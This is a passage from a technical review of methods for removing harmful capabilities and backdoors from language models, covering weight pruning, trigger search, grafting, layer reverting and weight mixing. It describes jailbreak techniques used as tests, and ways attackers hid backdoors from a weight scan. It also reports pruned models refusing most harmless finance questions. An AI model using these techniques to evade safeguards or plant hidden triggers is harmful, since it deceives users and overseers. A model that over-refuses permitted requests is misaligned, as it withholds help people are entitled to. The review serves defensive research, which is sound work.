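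The main tests used three models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if it complies and gives specific, relevant information, so a vague or garbled reply scores low even if it isn't a refusal.

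A model that refuses everything harmful would score near zero without any edit, so the researchers used jailbreaks, techniques for getting past refusals. One is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. With prefilling, pruning reduced the score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to zero in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The pruned models often returned to refusing partway through an answer that had begun by complying.

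The researchers tried several other attacks. In the table, each cell gives the harmfulness score before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request encoded as Base64 text | model can't decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Nonsense suffix found by automated search | 0.281 → 0.002 | attack failed | attack failed |
| Translation plus role-play instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
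| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

The main exception, shown in the last row, is an attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Pruning protected both Qwen models at every number of exchanges, but it protected Llama less once the prompt held eight or more. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.245 against 0.218.

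A harder test combines prefilling with pruning of the refusal weights, so that the model can't fall back on refusing. The pruned Llama scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 at 14 billion parameters and 0.46 at 32 billion, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 after pruning the refusal weights alone. Under this attack, B-TAP removed most of the harmful capability from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but left a good deal in the other two models.

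The reductions were larger on the kind of data the researchers used for tuning. They ran the same combined attack on held-out requests from AdvBench, the collection that also supplied the pruning examples, and picked the best setting that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five points. Harmfulness then fell by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one. The smaller reductions in the previous paragraph come from a different collection of requests, with one fixed setting for each model, so they are a better guide to what an owner could expect on new requests.

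### The cost in ordinary use

Pruning lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the smaller Qwen model. On a group of reasoning and language tests, Llama fell from 63% to 58% and Qwen from 66% to 62%. Of the abilities measured, instruction following declined most, mainly because the pruned models refused too often.

Standard benchmarks contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance. Models also learn to refuse some requests on this subject, such as help with insider trading.

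| Model | Long answers, before → after | Refusals, before → after | Apologies before answering, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 1.4% | 0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 45.9% |

The pruned Llama would be nearly useless for ordinary financial advice, which its benchmark scores do not reflect. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered the question anyway.

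The extra refusals do not explain the whole reduction in harmfulness. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often produced incoherent or repetitive text instead of a usable harmful answer. In one example, Qwen answered a request about poisoning food by repeating the letter "I" many times.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the pruned models could still recognise harm. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the models refused almost every time, so the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer. A second language model then rated the explanations out of 5, and the average fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The researchers describe these abilities as largely preserved. They did survive much better than the ability to generate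 harmful content, but that false alarm rate would be noticeable in content moderation.

### Whether the score finds the right weights

To test whether removing any 80,000 weights would stop harmful answers simply by damaging the model, the researchers pruned random weights, matching the targeted edit in the number removed from each part of the model and the distribution of their sizes. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably, so the result depends on which weights the edit removes.

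They also kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness too, but less than pruning the top-ranked weights did, and the gap grew as the attacks became stronger. In Llama, pruning the second group also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is informative, but there is no sharp cutoff below which weights stop contributing to harmful answers.

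The weights are also scattered across layers, so an owner who searched only a few layers would miss much of what B-TAP removes. The researchers could remove refusal by editing only five to seven neighbouring layers, at most 16% of any model's depth. But for harmful answers, they found no run of layers covering half of either Qwen model that matched the full edit. In Llama, half the layers were enough but a quarter were not.

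Some capabilities are harder to separate from the rest of the model. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 trivia questions in place of the harmful requests. As pruning reduced factual accuracy, it reduced the ability to write harmful answers roughly in proportion. They found no setting in any of the three models that removed factual knowledge and left other abilities intact, presumably because recalling facts relies on general language processing that the model uses for nearly everything. This result is more worrying for an owner who wants to remove dangerous knowledge than for one who wants to stop a style of response.

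How much harmfulness pruning can remove also depends on the model's earlier training. When Orgad and colleagues allowed a loss of up to five points of trivia accuracy, pruning removed 92% of harmfulness under prefilling from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 48% from the version without instruction and safety training. In OLMo-3-7B, with refusal disabled and a ten-point limit, pruning removed 39% of harmfulness after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others. They suggest that safety training gathers the weights needed for harmful answers into a smaller, more separate set. They did not control the training, so they can't tell whether the cause was the type of training or the amount. Model size also mattered, as pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at all in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

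Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for the behaviour, meaning that removing them greatly reduces it. The weights aren't sufficient, because a model with only those weights and zeros everywhere else doesn't work at all. The rest of the mechanism is part of the model's general language ability, which the edit has to leave in place. The remaining weights might let the behaviour return, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples did largely restore it.

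### Pruning after a harmful fine-tune

B-TAP began with models whose safety training was intact, but a model with a harmful fine-tune may already have stopped refusing harmful requests. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that training on ordinary medical, legal or programming data can accidentally weaken refusals, even without any harmful examples.

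Huang and colleagues proposed pruning the model after fine-tuning in *Antidote* (2024). The developer uses harmful examples to find the weights most responsible for harmful answers, then removes them in a single step. Because the pruning comes last, the developer does not need to control how the fine-tuning was done.

B-TAP's results make a limitation of pruning after fine-tuning easier to see. A harmful fine-tune may both strengthen the weights that produce harmful answers and overwrite the ones that produce refusals. Zeroing weights can address the first change but can't restore the overwritten values. The models in which Orgad and colleagues had disabled refusal often produced nonsense after pruning. A fine-tuned model that had lost its refusals might do the same, which would make it less dangerous but would not restore its ability to decline a request clearly.

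Orgad and colleagues tested the opposite order, pruning first and then fine-tuning for one pass on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They used no jailbreak afterwards.

| Model | Harmfulness after fine-tuning, unpruned | Harmfulness after fine-tuning, pruned first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Pruning in advance gave Llama strong protection against this accidental damage but helped the largest model much less. These figures do not measure how well pruning works after the damage is done. In related experiments, the researchers pruned models before fine-tuning them on harmful advice about a narrow subject, which reduced the spread of harmful advice to other subjects.

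Choosing between repair methods is hard because researchers seldom test them on the same model. Seth and colleagues note that researchers typically create their own damaged model, write their own version of the repair and use their own judge to score the answers. They sort methods that edit a finished model by how much they change, from all the weights down to single layers, neurons or small circuits. More precise edits depend more on finding the right location. Seth and colleagues also cite a finding that safety and general ability do not occupy cleanly separate directions among the changes fine-tuning makes. This is a reason to doubt that a precise edit will always be possible, though it doesn't contradict B-TAP, which looks for individual weights rather than directions.

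### Removing a skill by ablating neurons or weights

To remove unwanted skills, Pochinkov and Schoots ranked neurons in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) by their importance to the target skill relative to their importance to the model's overall performance, then pruned the highest-ranked ones. Removing individual weights would be a finer edit.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an appendix on rejected methods. The researchers tried to remove the ability to write Python code from Pythia-14M, a very small language model, while preserving its ability to predict ordinary text from Wikipedia. They chose Python because it gave a clear signal, not because it was harmful.

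To ablate neurons, they found those that were most active on Python and least active on the other text, and removed them. To ablate weights, they scored each connection by multiplying the activations at its two ends:

relevance = activation before the weight × activation after the weight

If a neuron with activation 2 feeds one with activation 3, the connection between them has a relevance of 2 × 3 = 6. Relevance measures how much the connection is used when the model processes Python. It doesn't measure whether the connection affects the final answer, as a gradient does by tracking how a small change in the weight changes the output.

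Ablating weights worked "dramatically better" than ablating neurons, and gradient-based methods worked better still, though the appendix gives no figures for either difference. Sondej and colleagues used a demanding comparison. They ranked methods by how badly the model still predicted Python after retraining on it, and rejected any run that raised the loss on ordinary text by more than a small fixed amount. Nearly every method removed the skill at first, but in most cases retraining quickly restored it.

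The gradient methods changed weights gradually instead of setting them to zero, and recalculated the gradients as training went on. In another experiment, Sondej and colleagues located the relevant weights only once, before making any changes, and used that result throughout. This worked about as well as their full method early on but fell behind later, apparently because the initial result no longer matched the changed model. B-TAP also scores the weights only once, so scoring them again after the first edit might find weights that the first round missed. The test on a 14-million-parameter model can't establish that this would help in a model hundreds of times larger.

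Sondej and colleagues also found that changing the second set of weights in an MLP block, or the attention weights that determine which words the model attends to, badly damaged general performance and did little to remove the skill. Changing the weights that feed directly into an MLP's activation function worked best. Their explanation is that only these weights can switch a neuron off, which keeps later training from changing it.

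### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

To score how responsible each weight is for a backdoor, a model's owner needs inputs that activate it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) try to generate such inputs in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Their method, DeCNIP, doesn't require the owner to know the trigger, but it assumes that the backdoor makes a language model answer harmful requests.

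DeCNIP puts a three-token string, initially "!!!", in front of each harmful request. It then uses gradients to replace one token at a time, looking for a string that makes the model's output resemble its output on harmless requests. The strings it finds look nothing like the real triggers. For example, it found "! grpc!" for a Llama-3.1 model whose trigger was "BadMagic". On average, these strings worked about as well as the real triggers.

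The next step compares each neuron's average activation in two situations:

- *A*_normal, the midpoint between its average on harmless requests and its average on harmful requests without a trigger
- *A*_trig, its average on harmful requests with the found strings

DeCNIP selects a neuron if both values are positive and *A*_trig exceeds *A*_normal by more than both η and a fraction λ of *A*_normal. For Llama-2, the settings were η = 1 and λ = 0.25. A neuron whose value rises from 3 to 5 qualifies, because the increase is 2, or 67%. In parts of the MLP without an activation function, a neuron also qualifies if its value changes sign and moves by more than η. The rules select about 0.1% of neurons.

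Finally, the method multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor α, so despite its name, DeCNIP shrinks weights rather than pruning them. With α close to zero, the backdoors stayed weak but the models became much worse at coding and conversation, so even this small group of neurons evidently contributed to those abilities. The paper gives α as 0.01 in its list of settings but 0.1 in its text, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to test both.

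Li, Han and colleagues tested four kinds of backdoor in each of five models, using 712 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) with the real triggers.

| Model | No defence | Gradient-based pruning | Fine-tuning on safety data | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 28.0% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 50.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
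| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 31.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

DeCNIP reduced the average from 65.2% to 2.5%. It was least effective on two of the backdoors in Llama-2, which still worked about 16% of the time. For the strings found by the search, the paper reports an average of 2.9% after the edit, but its individual results average 3.4%. Most of the discrepancy comes from Qwen3, whose average is 0.01% in one table and 2.08% in another.

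DeCNIP lowered general performance a little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the average fell from 7.6 to about 7.3, whereas gradient-based pruning reduced it to 3.7. Three defences not shown in the table scored slightly higher than DeCNIP, at about 7.4, but left average ASRs of 38% to 52%. Safety fine-tuning matched DeCNIP's ASR on Qwen2.5 but cut that model's success on programming problems from 75% to below 1%. The utility tests covered conversation, programming and general instructions, but not harmless requests that sound harmful, which B-TAP's models refused too often.

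Activations did better than gradients here, whereas Sondej and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that DeCNIP compares activations on the same harmful requests with and without a trigger, so much of what the two sets have in common cancels out. The activation scores for Python had no such closely matched pair. Li, Han and colleagues also ran the gradient method mostly at its default settings after adapting it to open-ended text, so it might have done better with more tuning.

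The researchers ran DeCNIP with information that a real owner would not have. The search kept a string only if its success rate reached a threshold, which they set at 90% of the real trigger's rate. An owner who didn't know the trigger would have to guess the threshold.

A more basic doubt is whether the strings DeCNIP's search finds depend on the backdoor. Similar searches can produce strings that jailbreak models with no backdoor, as the nonsense suffix did with the ordinary Llama model in the B-TAP experiments. Running DeCNIP's search on clean copies of the five models would show how many of its strings depend on the backdoor. The edit did weaken the real triggers, so it affected something the backdoors needed, but that could be a general mechanism for producing harmful answers and not the backdoor itself. This difference may matter little to an owner if the backdoor unlocks harmful answers.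 But if the backdoor changes the model's tone or inserts flaws into code, the search would have no harmful requests to start from, and an owner who did not know the behaviour would not know what to look for.

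## Where in the weight difference a behaviour sits

B-TAP and DeCNIP search a finished model for the weights or neurons that support a behaviour. An owner who has the base model can search the weight difference instead. They can add part of the difference to the base model to see whether the behaviour appears, or remove that part from the fine-tuned model to see whether the behaviour stops. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weights.

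### Grafting a skill onto the base model

Panigrahi and colleagues use the first test. They look for a very small part of the weight difference that gives the base model nearly all of the fine-tuned skill. Write Δ for the weight difference and, as before, *k* = 1 − *m* for the mask with a one for every weight that keeps its fine-tuned value. The grafted model is

grafted weights = base weights + *k* ⊙ Δ,

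and the search is

minimise over *k*: *L*(base weights + *k* ⊙ Δ), with at most *s* ones in *k*.

Here *L* is the loss on the fine-tuning task, and *s* limits the size of the region, which is the set of weights whose mask value is one.

Gradient descent needs to make small changes, and a mask of zeros and ones doesn't allow any. The researchers therefore give each weight *j* an adjustable number *S*ⱼ and pass it through the sigmoid function σ(*S*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*S*)), which turns any number into a value between zero and one. They begin with a starting mask that marks the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning, and set

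- *k*ⱼ = σ(*S*ⱼ) for a weight outside the starting mask
- *k*ⱼ = 1 − σ(*S*ⱼ) for a weight inside it

Every *S*ⱼ starts well below zero, so *k* is almost equal to the starting mask. At *S* = −5, a weight outside the mask has *k* = 0.007 and stays close to its base value. If the search raises *S* to 2, *k* becomes 0.88 and the weight has largely joined the region. For a weight inside the mask, the same change would lower *k* from 0.993 to 0.12. The researchers take only 100 gradient steps because they found that this kept the region small without an extra penalty on its size.

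### How small the region can be

The main tests used RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 100 million weights, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. With 4,096 training examples per class, a region of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. With 64 examples per class, three of the 13 tasks fell short, at 93% to 94%.

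These percentages slightly overstate the method's effect, because the base model could already do some of the tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted random regions of the same size. Grafting so few random weights should barely change the base model, so the resulting scores are a reasonable estimate of its original performance.

| Task | Random region | Learned region | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
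|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 77.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% | all |
| News topic (AG News) | 65.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 94% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 50.7% | 84.7% | 88.0% | 91% |
| Do these two questions mean the same? (QQP, F1 score) | 51.6% | 76.3% | 79.6% | 88% |

The last column divides the learned region's gain over the random region by the gain from full fine-tuning. By this measure, one weight in ten thousand accounts for about nine tenths of the full fine-tuning gain.

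The weights that moved furthest are a useful starting point, and many of them remain in the final region, but on their own they work much worse than a learned region of the same small size. An owner who takes only the largest entries in the weight difference would therefore miss much of the skill. Choosing the weights to which the base model was most sensitive before fine-tuning gave a score of only 65.1% on QNLI, and fewer than 10% of the weights in the two regions combined appeared in both.

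Most of the learned regions were concentrated in the middle layers. Within a layer, they were mainly in the first set of MLP weights, the attention weights that determine what information moves between positions, and the weights that rescale activations between blocks. Other settings can require larger regions, such as about 0.05% of the weights for GPT-2, and 0.03% for RoBERTa when the researchers trained it on up to 50,000 examples per class.

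The rest of the weight difference, which grafting discards, contributed little to accuracy but changed some answers and made the models more overconfident. On tasks that compare two sentences, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave different answers to about 11% of the test questions. The average calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 13.2 points for the fine-tuned models and 3.6 for the grafted models.

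### How the optimiser affects the result

Panigrahi and colleagues trained these models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When they switched to AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, they found no sparse region that performed well on either task they plotted, SST-2 or QNLI. The fine-tuned models were about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

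AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which probably explains the difference. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.01, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, whereas AdamW moves both about equally far. Over many steps, AdamW can therefore spread the fine-tuning across many weights that each contribute a little.

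The researchers recovered sparse regions by adding a penalty on movement to the training loss:

training loss = task loss + 0.001 × Σⱼ |Δⱼ|

Under this penalty, a weight moves away from its base value only if the move lowers the training loss by more than it raises the penalty. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could use the penalty to make later edits easier. Someone who receives a finished model can't apply it, and an attacker would have no reason to.

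When Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks together, AdamW produced small regions even without the penalty. The regions for different tasks overlapped little, and each helped only its own task and a few similar ones. The researchers suggest that learning several tasks at once makes the model more likely to store them in separate regions. A backdoor planted during broad instruction training might be easier to locate for the same reason, but results from eight classification tasks don't establish this.

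### Why a sufficient region may be useless for removal

A region is sufficient for a behaviour if adding its changes to the base model produces the behaviour. It is necessary if taking its changes out of the fine-tuned model stops the behaviour:

- sufficient: base weights + *k* ⊙ Δ shows the behaviour
- necessary: fine-tuned weights − *k* ⊙ Δ does not

Grafting tests whether a set of weight changes is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but removing the behaviour depends on which changes are necessary for it. The two can differ widely. Suppose a model has three blocks, A, B and C, and fine-tuning has changed each block so that it adds one point to a score. The behaviour appears whenever the score is at least one.

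| Blocks with fine-tuned weights | Score | Behaviour appears? |
|---|---|---|
| A only (A grafted onto the base model) | 1 | yes |
| A, B and C (the fine-tuned model) | 3 | yes |
| B and C (A reverted) | 2 | yes |
| C only (A and B reverted) | 1 | yes |
| none (all three reverted) | 0 | no |

Grafting, which searches for the smallest sufficient region, would correctly return a single block, say A. But reverting A would change nothing, because B and C can each produce the behaviour without it. Testing the blocks by reverting them one at a time would wrongly make all three look harmless, and weight attribution has the same weakness.

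Grafting a region gives exactly the same model as reverting everything outside it. The RoBERTa results therefore show that the other 99.99% of the weight difference is mostly unnecessary for the skill. The grafted 0.01% may not be necessary either, because the other changes might contain a second copy of the skill.

Panigrahi and colleagues mention unlearning as a possible application, but in the body of their paper they don't report any experiment where they revert the learned region and measure what remains. Their eight-task model would suit this test. If reverting the region for one task destroyed that skill and left the other seven intact, the region would be both necessary for the skill and specific to it.

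Later experiments have used larger and smaller grafts. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes copying whole layers from a model trained for reasoning into a matching instruction-tuned model. The researchers repeated the graft at many depths, shifting its starting point by two layers each time, which tests whether the location matters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) moves the weights of one attention head from a late stage of training into an earlier version of the same model. It calls the result "partial sufficiency", since the head changes the early model's behaviour but doesn't reconstruct the whole computation. Both experiments add weights to a model that lacks them, so they can't show which weights an owner would have to remove to eliminate a behaviour.

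A behaviour can also depend on a chain of steps, all of which are necessary. *BadEngram* (2026) describes an example in a small language model with a separate memory. The model looks up an address in the memory, retrieves a stored value, passes it through a gate and adds the result to its other calculations. The researchers planted a backdoor and then disrupted each of these four stages separately, for instance by closing the gate or substituting the value that clean text would retrieve. Each disruption reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 0.4%. An owner could therefore disable this backdoor by disrupting any one stage, whereas the owner of the three-block model has to find and revert every copy.

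### Undoing the updates in a backdoored Llama

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) tested removal directly. They took a backdoored copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 blocks, and undid selected parts of the weight difference while leaving the rest in place.

| Change to the backdoored model | Result |
|---|---|
| Undo all attention updates | backdoor still works |
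| Undo all MLP updates | backdoor gone |
| Undo MLP updates in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | backdoor still works |
| Undo MLP updates in 12 or more consecutive blocks | backdoor gone |
| Undo MLP updates in four to six blocks, and attention updates as well | backdoor gone |
| Shuffle the MLP updates between blocks | backdoor still works |

According to the first two rows, the MLP updates as a group are necessary for the backdoor and the attention updates are not. Undoing the attention updates is the same as grafting on only the MLP updates, apart from any changes outside these two kinds of block. The same rows therefore show that the MLP updates can produce the backdoor without the attention updates, but not the reverse.

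The attention updates still make the backdoor harder to remove. It survived the loss of up to 11 consecutive MLP updates, about a third of the model's depth, when the attention updates were in place, but losing four to six was enough to stop it when they were not. Li and Kim suggest that attention amplifies the trigger's signal, while the MLP layers hold the link between the trigger and the response. An owner who tested only the attention updates would wrongly conclude that they had no part in the backdoor.

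The shuffling result is perhaps the most surprising, since it means that an MLP update learned in one block can work in another. This is plausible because each block adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model, so later blocks can use an earlier block's output. If the trigger leaves a similar pattern in that list at many depths, an update that responds to the pattern may work at those depths too.

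Li and Kim conclude that the backdoor is stored redundantly and that activation in any single block can carry through to the output. The redundancy claim is well supported, because no short run of MLP updates was necessary for the backdoor. The single-block claim is hard to reconcile with their own table. Undoing 12 blocks stops the backdoor even though the other 20 keep their poisoned updates, so one block can hardly be enough in that test. Yet Li and Kim also write that the backdoor survives the removal of large segments as long as "a few updated MLPs remain".

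The table would fit the idea that the blocks' contributions add up better than the idea that there are 32 complete copies of the backdoor. Suppose that each MLP update contributes one point, and that the backdoor needs 21 points with the attention updates and 27 without them. Undoing 11 MLP updates leaves 21 points, which is just enough, and undoing 12 leaves too few. Without the attention updates, all 32 MLP updates together are enough, but undoing six leaves only 26 points. The point values are invented to match the table, and this account does not explain the claim that a few remaining updates are enough.

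If the blocks' contributions add up, an owner can stop the backdoor by reverting about a third of the MLP updates, but the remaining updates may make it easy to relearn. If every block holds a complete copy, the owner has to revert nearly all the updates. Li and Kim report only whether the backdoor persisted, not its attack success rates, so their results don't show whether it weakened gradually as they reverted more blocks or stopped abruptly at 12.

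Attention seems to matter more in some models than in others. When Li and Kim tried to remove a backdoor from Mistral-7B by editing only selected MLP channels, the attack success rate stayed high. Editing attention heads as well reduced it to 53% with two heads, 23% with four and 8% with eight, compared with 100% before any edit. These tests used their full removal method, which resets suspicious components and briefly retrains the model, so they aren't directly comparable with the Llama experiments. But they show that a rule learned from Llama, such as editing only the MLP layers, can fail on another model of similar size.

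### Why studies disagree about which layers matter

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) had earlier found backdoor behaviour to be more localised. They planted backdoors that made versions of GPT-2 produce toxic text, and found that the early MLP layers and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model) mattered most.

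Some of the evidence comes from a three-layer toy model trained on sequences of positive and negative words. A trigger word made the model switch from positive to negative words. The researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its average output on text without the trigger, then measured the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. In the version with two kinds of word, this share was 0.35 before any replacement. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLP layers reduced it to zero. Replacing that of the second attention layer raised it to 0.44, and replacing that of the third lowered it to 0.08. Replacing that of the first attention layer also reduced the share to zero, but the model's output no longer made sense.

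Every MLP layer in the toy model was necessary, whereas Llama could lose the MLP updates in any 11 consecutive blocks. Part of the reason may be size, since a three-layer model has little room for spare copies. The methods also differ, because replacing a layer's output with an average discards everything the layer does in response to a particular input, including what it learned before the poisoning, while undoing an update removes only what the poisoning added. A layer in the toy model could therefore appear necessary because the model needs it for ordinary text, even if the poisoning had barely changed it.

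Lamparth and Reuel also tried freezing components while planting the backdoor. With the MLP layers frozen, the toy models still learned it, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% smaller. The MLP layers were evidently the easiest place to store the backdoor, but not the only one. The embeddings are not essential in every model either, since Li and Kim report that their backdoor worked in the same redundant way when they kept the trigger's embeddings fixed.

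*Plato's Form* (2026) cites other findings that backdoors in language models lie mostly in the intermediate layers. The defence it proposes computes a score for each layer and edits only the layers above the point where the score rises sharply. It leaves the lower layers alone because changing them could damage basic language processing. If a backdoor relied on early layers, as in GPT-2, this rule would leave part of it in place.

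*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studies backdoors that appear only after someone compresses a model by rounding its weights. In Gemma-2B, which has 18 blocks, the researchers applied a correction to the first six blocks, the middle six or the last six. A stronger correction lowered the attack success rate in all three cases, so every part of the model contributed. Correcting the last six blocks gave the largest reduction, but the researchers also tested stronger corrections there, which may account for some of the advantage.

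These results come from different models, attacks and tests, and they don't support a general rule about which layers to edit. The most consistent finding is that a backdoor spans several layers. A model owner choosing which layers to revert should therefore test wide ranges as well as narrow ones, and shouldn't rule out a layer because reverting it alone had no effect.

### Reading the trigger without finding the mechanism

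The weight difference can contain clear evidence of a backdoor even in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The models normally gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but they agreed with the user when the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

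The method looks for tokens to which the fine-tuning has made the model respond unusually strongly. For a token *t* at layer *l*, it calculates

salience(*t*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*ₗ(*t*)‖ over the layer's input weights,

where Δ*W* is the change in one table of weights and *x*ₗ(*t*) is what that table receives when the base model reads the token. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token. Any fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens, however. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the salience scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score in clean fine-tunes and divides by its standard deviation. The method reports the token with the highest result at any of the layers it scans.

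For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two model families, it identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, without running the suspect model. But when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan covers only input weights in every second layer from 0 to 8, so restoring them leaves many of the changes in the same part of the model untouched.

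Wider resets had more effect. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor. Khilar then reset layers cumulatively, and stopping the backdoor took 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. These results agree with Li and Kim that a short run of layers is not enough, and with Lamparth and Reuel that the early part of the model matters. All the main experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters and one artificial task, so they can't show whether the early layers would matter as much in a model the size of Llama-2-7B.

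The trace in the weight difference can also remain after the backdoor stops working. One of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor during further training, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. Finding a trace therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor works or reliably show which weights an edit should change.

An attacker can choose the location, too. Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 during the poisoned training, and the backdoor still reached full strength in the layers above. Reverting the frozen layers would change nothing because they already have their base values. In another test, Khilar froze layers 0 to 12 and then filled them with random changes of a realistic size. The backdoor worked every time in all eight models, and the scan failed on every one because it didn't cover the layers that now held the trigger's trace. A different attacker trained the model with a penalty on the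 score that the scan uses. This hid the trigger from the scan in both backdoors tested without weakening either.

Knowing the trigger was more useful than knowing which weights were linked to it. In 17 backdoored models, Khilar edited layers 0 to 5 so that they no longer responded to the direction associated with the recovered token. The average ASR fell from 100% to 14%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 82%. The edit met all of Khilar's criteria for success in 14 of the models. It probably worked better than restoring the scanned weights because the base model's weights can still respond to the token and pass that signal to layers that the poisoning changed, whereas the edited weights largely cannot.

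An owner who has recovered the token may not need to edit the model. In a comparison on six models, deleting the token from each prompt reduced the average attack success rate to 5%, while the weight edit reduced it to 10%. Deleting the token also left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged. But the edit remains in place when the owner passes the model to someone else, who might not filter the prompts.

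## Reverting, mixing or subtracting the weight difference

An owner who can't tell which part of the weight difference carries a behaviour can reduce the whole difference. This avoids searching for particular weights or layers, but it also weakens the useful fine-tuning. Researchers have therefore looked for edits that remove more of the behaviour than of everything else.

### Subtracting and mixing are the same operation

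If the owner subtracts a fraction λ of the weight difference Δ, the new weights are

fine-tuned weights − λΔ = (1 − λ) × fine-tuned weights + λ × base weights.

Subtracting 40% of the weight difference therefore gives the same model as mixing 60% of the fine-tuned weights with 40% of the base weights. In the four-weight model from the first section, fine-tuning moved the third weight from −0.2 to 0.9. Subtraction gives 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.46, and mixing gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.46. The useful change in the first weight also shrinks by 40%, from 0.1 to 0.06.

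Mixing can succeed only if the unwanted behaviour fails before the useful skill does as the weight difference is scaled down. Suppose a backdoor needs at least 70% of the difference and the skill needs at least 50%. Subtracting 40% leaves 60%, which stops the backdoor and keeps the skill. If the skill needs 70% and the backdoor only 50%, any mix that stops the backdoor also loses the skill.

The owner can replace Δ with a vector estimated from examples of the behaviour alone. The edited model then doesn't have to lie between the fine-tuned model and the base, and the owner may not need the base. The result depends on how well the estimated vector matches the changes that produce the behaviour.

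Alternatively, the owner can replace some modules completely and leave the rest unchanged. A module here is one weight matrix in one layer, such as the first matrix in an MLP block. The replacement can come from the base model or from a proxy, which is another model with the same architecture and a similar task.

| Edit | New weights | What the owner must have |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the whole model | fine-tuned − λΔ | the base model, and data for choosing λ |
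| Subtract a trigger vector τ | fine-tuned − ατ | inputs with the real or a reconstructed trigger, and clean data for choosing α |
| Replace chosen modules | (1 − *m*) ⊙ fine-tuned + *m* ⊙ proxy | a proxy model and some of the training data |
| Add a safety vector | fine-tuned + α × (safety-trained copy − original) | the original model and a copy with extra safety training |
| Unload an adapter | fine-tuned − adapter | the adapter in a separate file |

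### Mixing whole models

Fine-mixing (Zhang et al., 2022) mixes a backdoored language model's weights with the original pre-trained weights, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small amount of clean data. The defender needs the original weights and the clean data but does not have to know the trigger.

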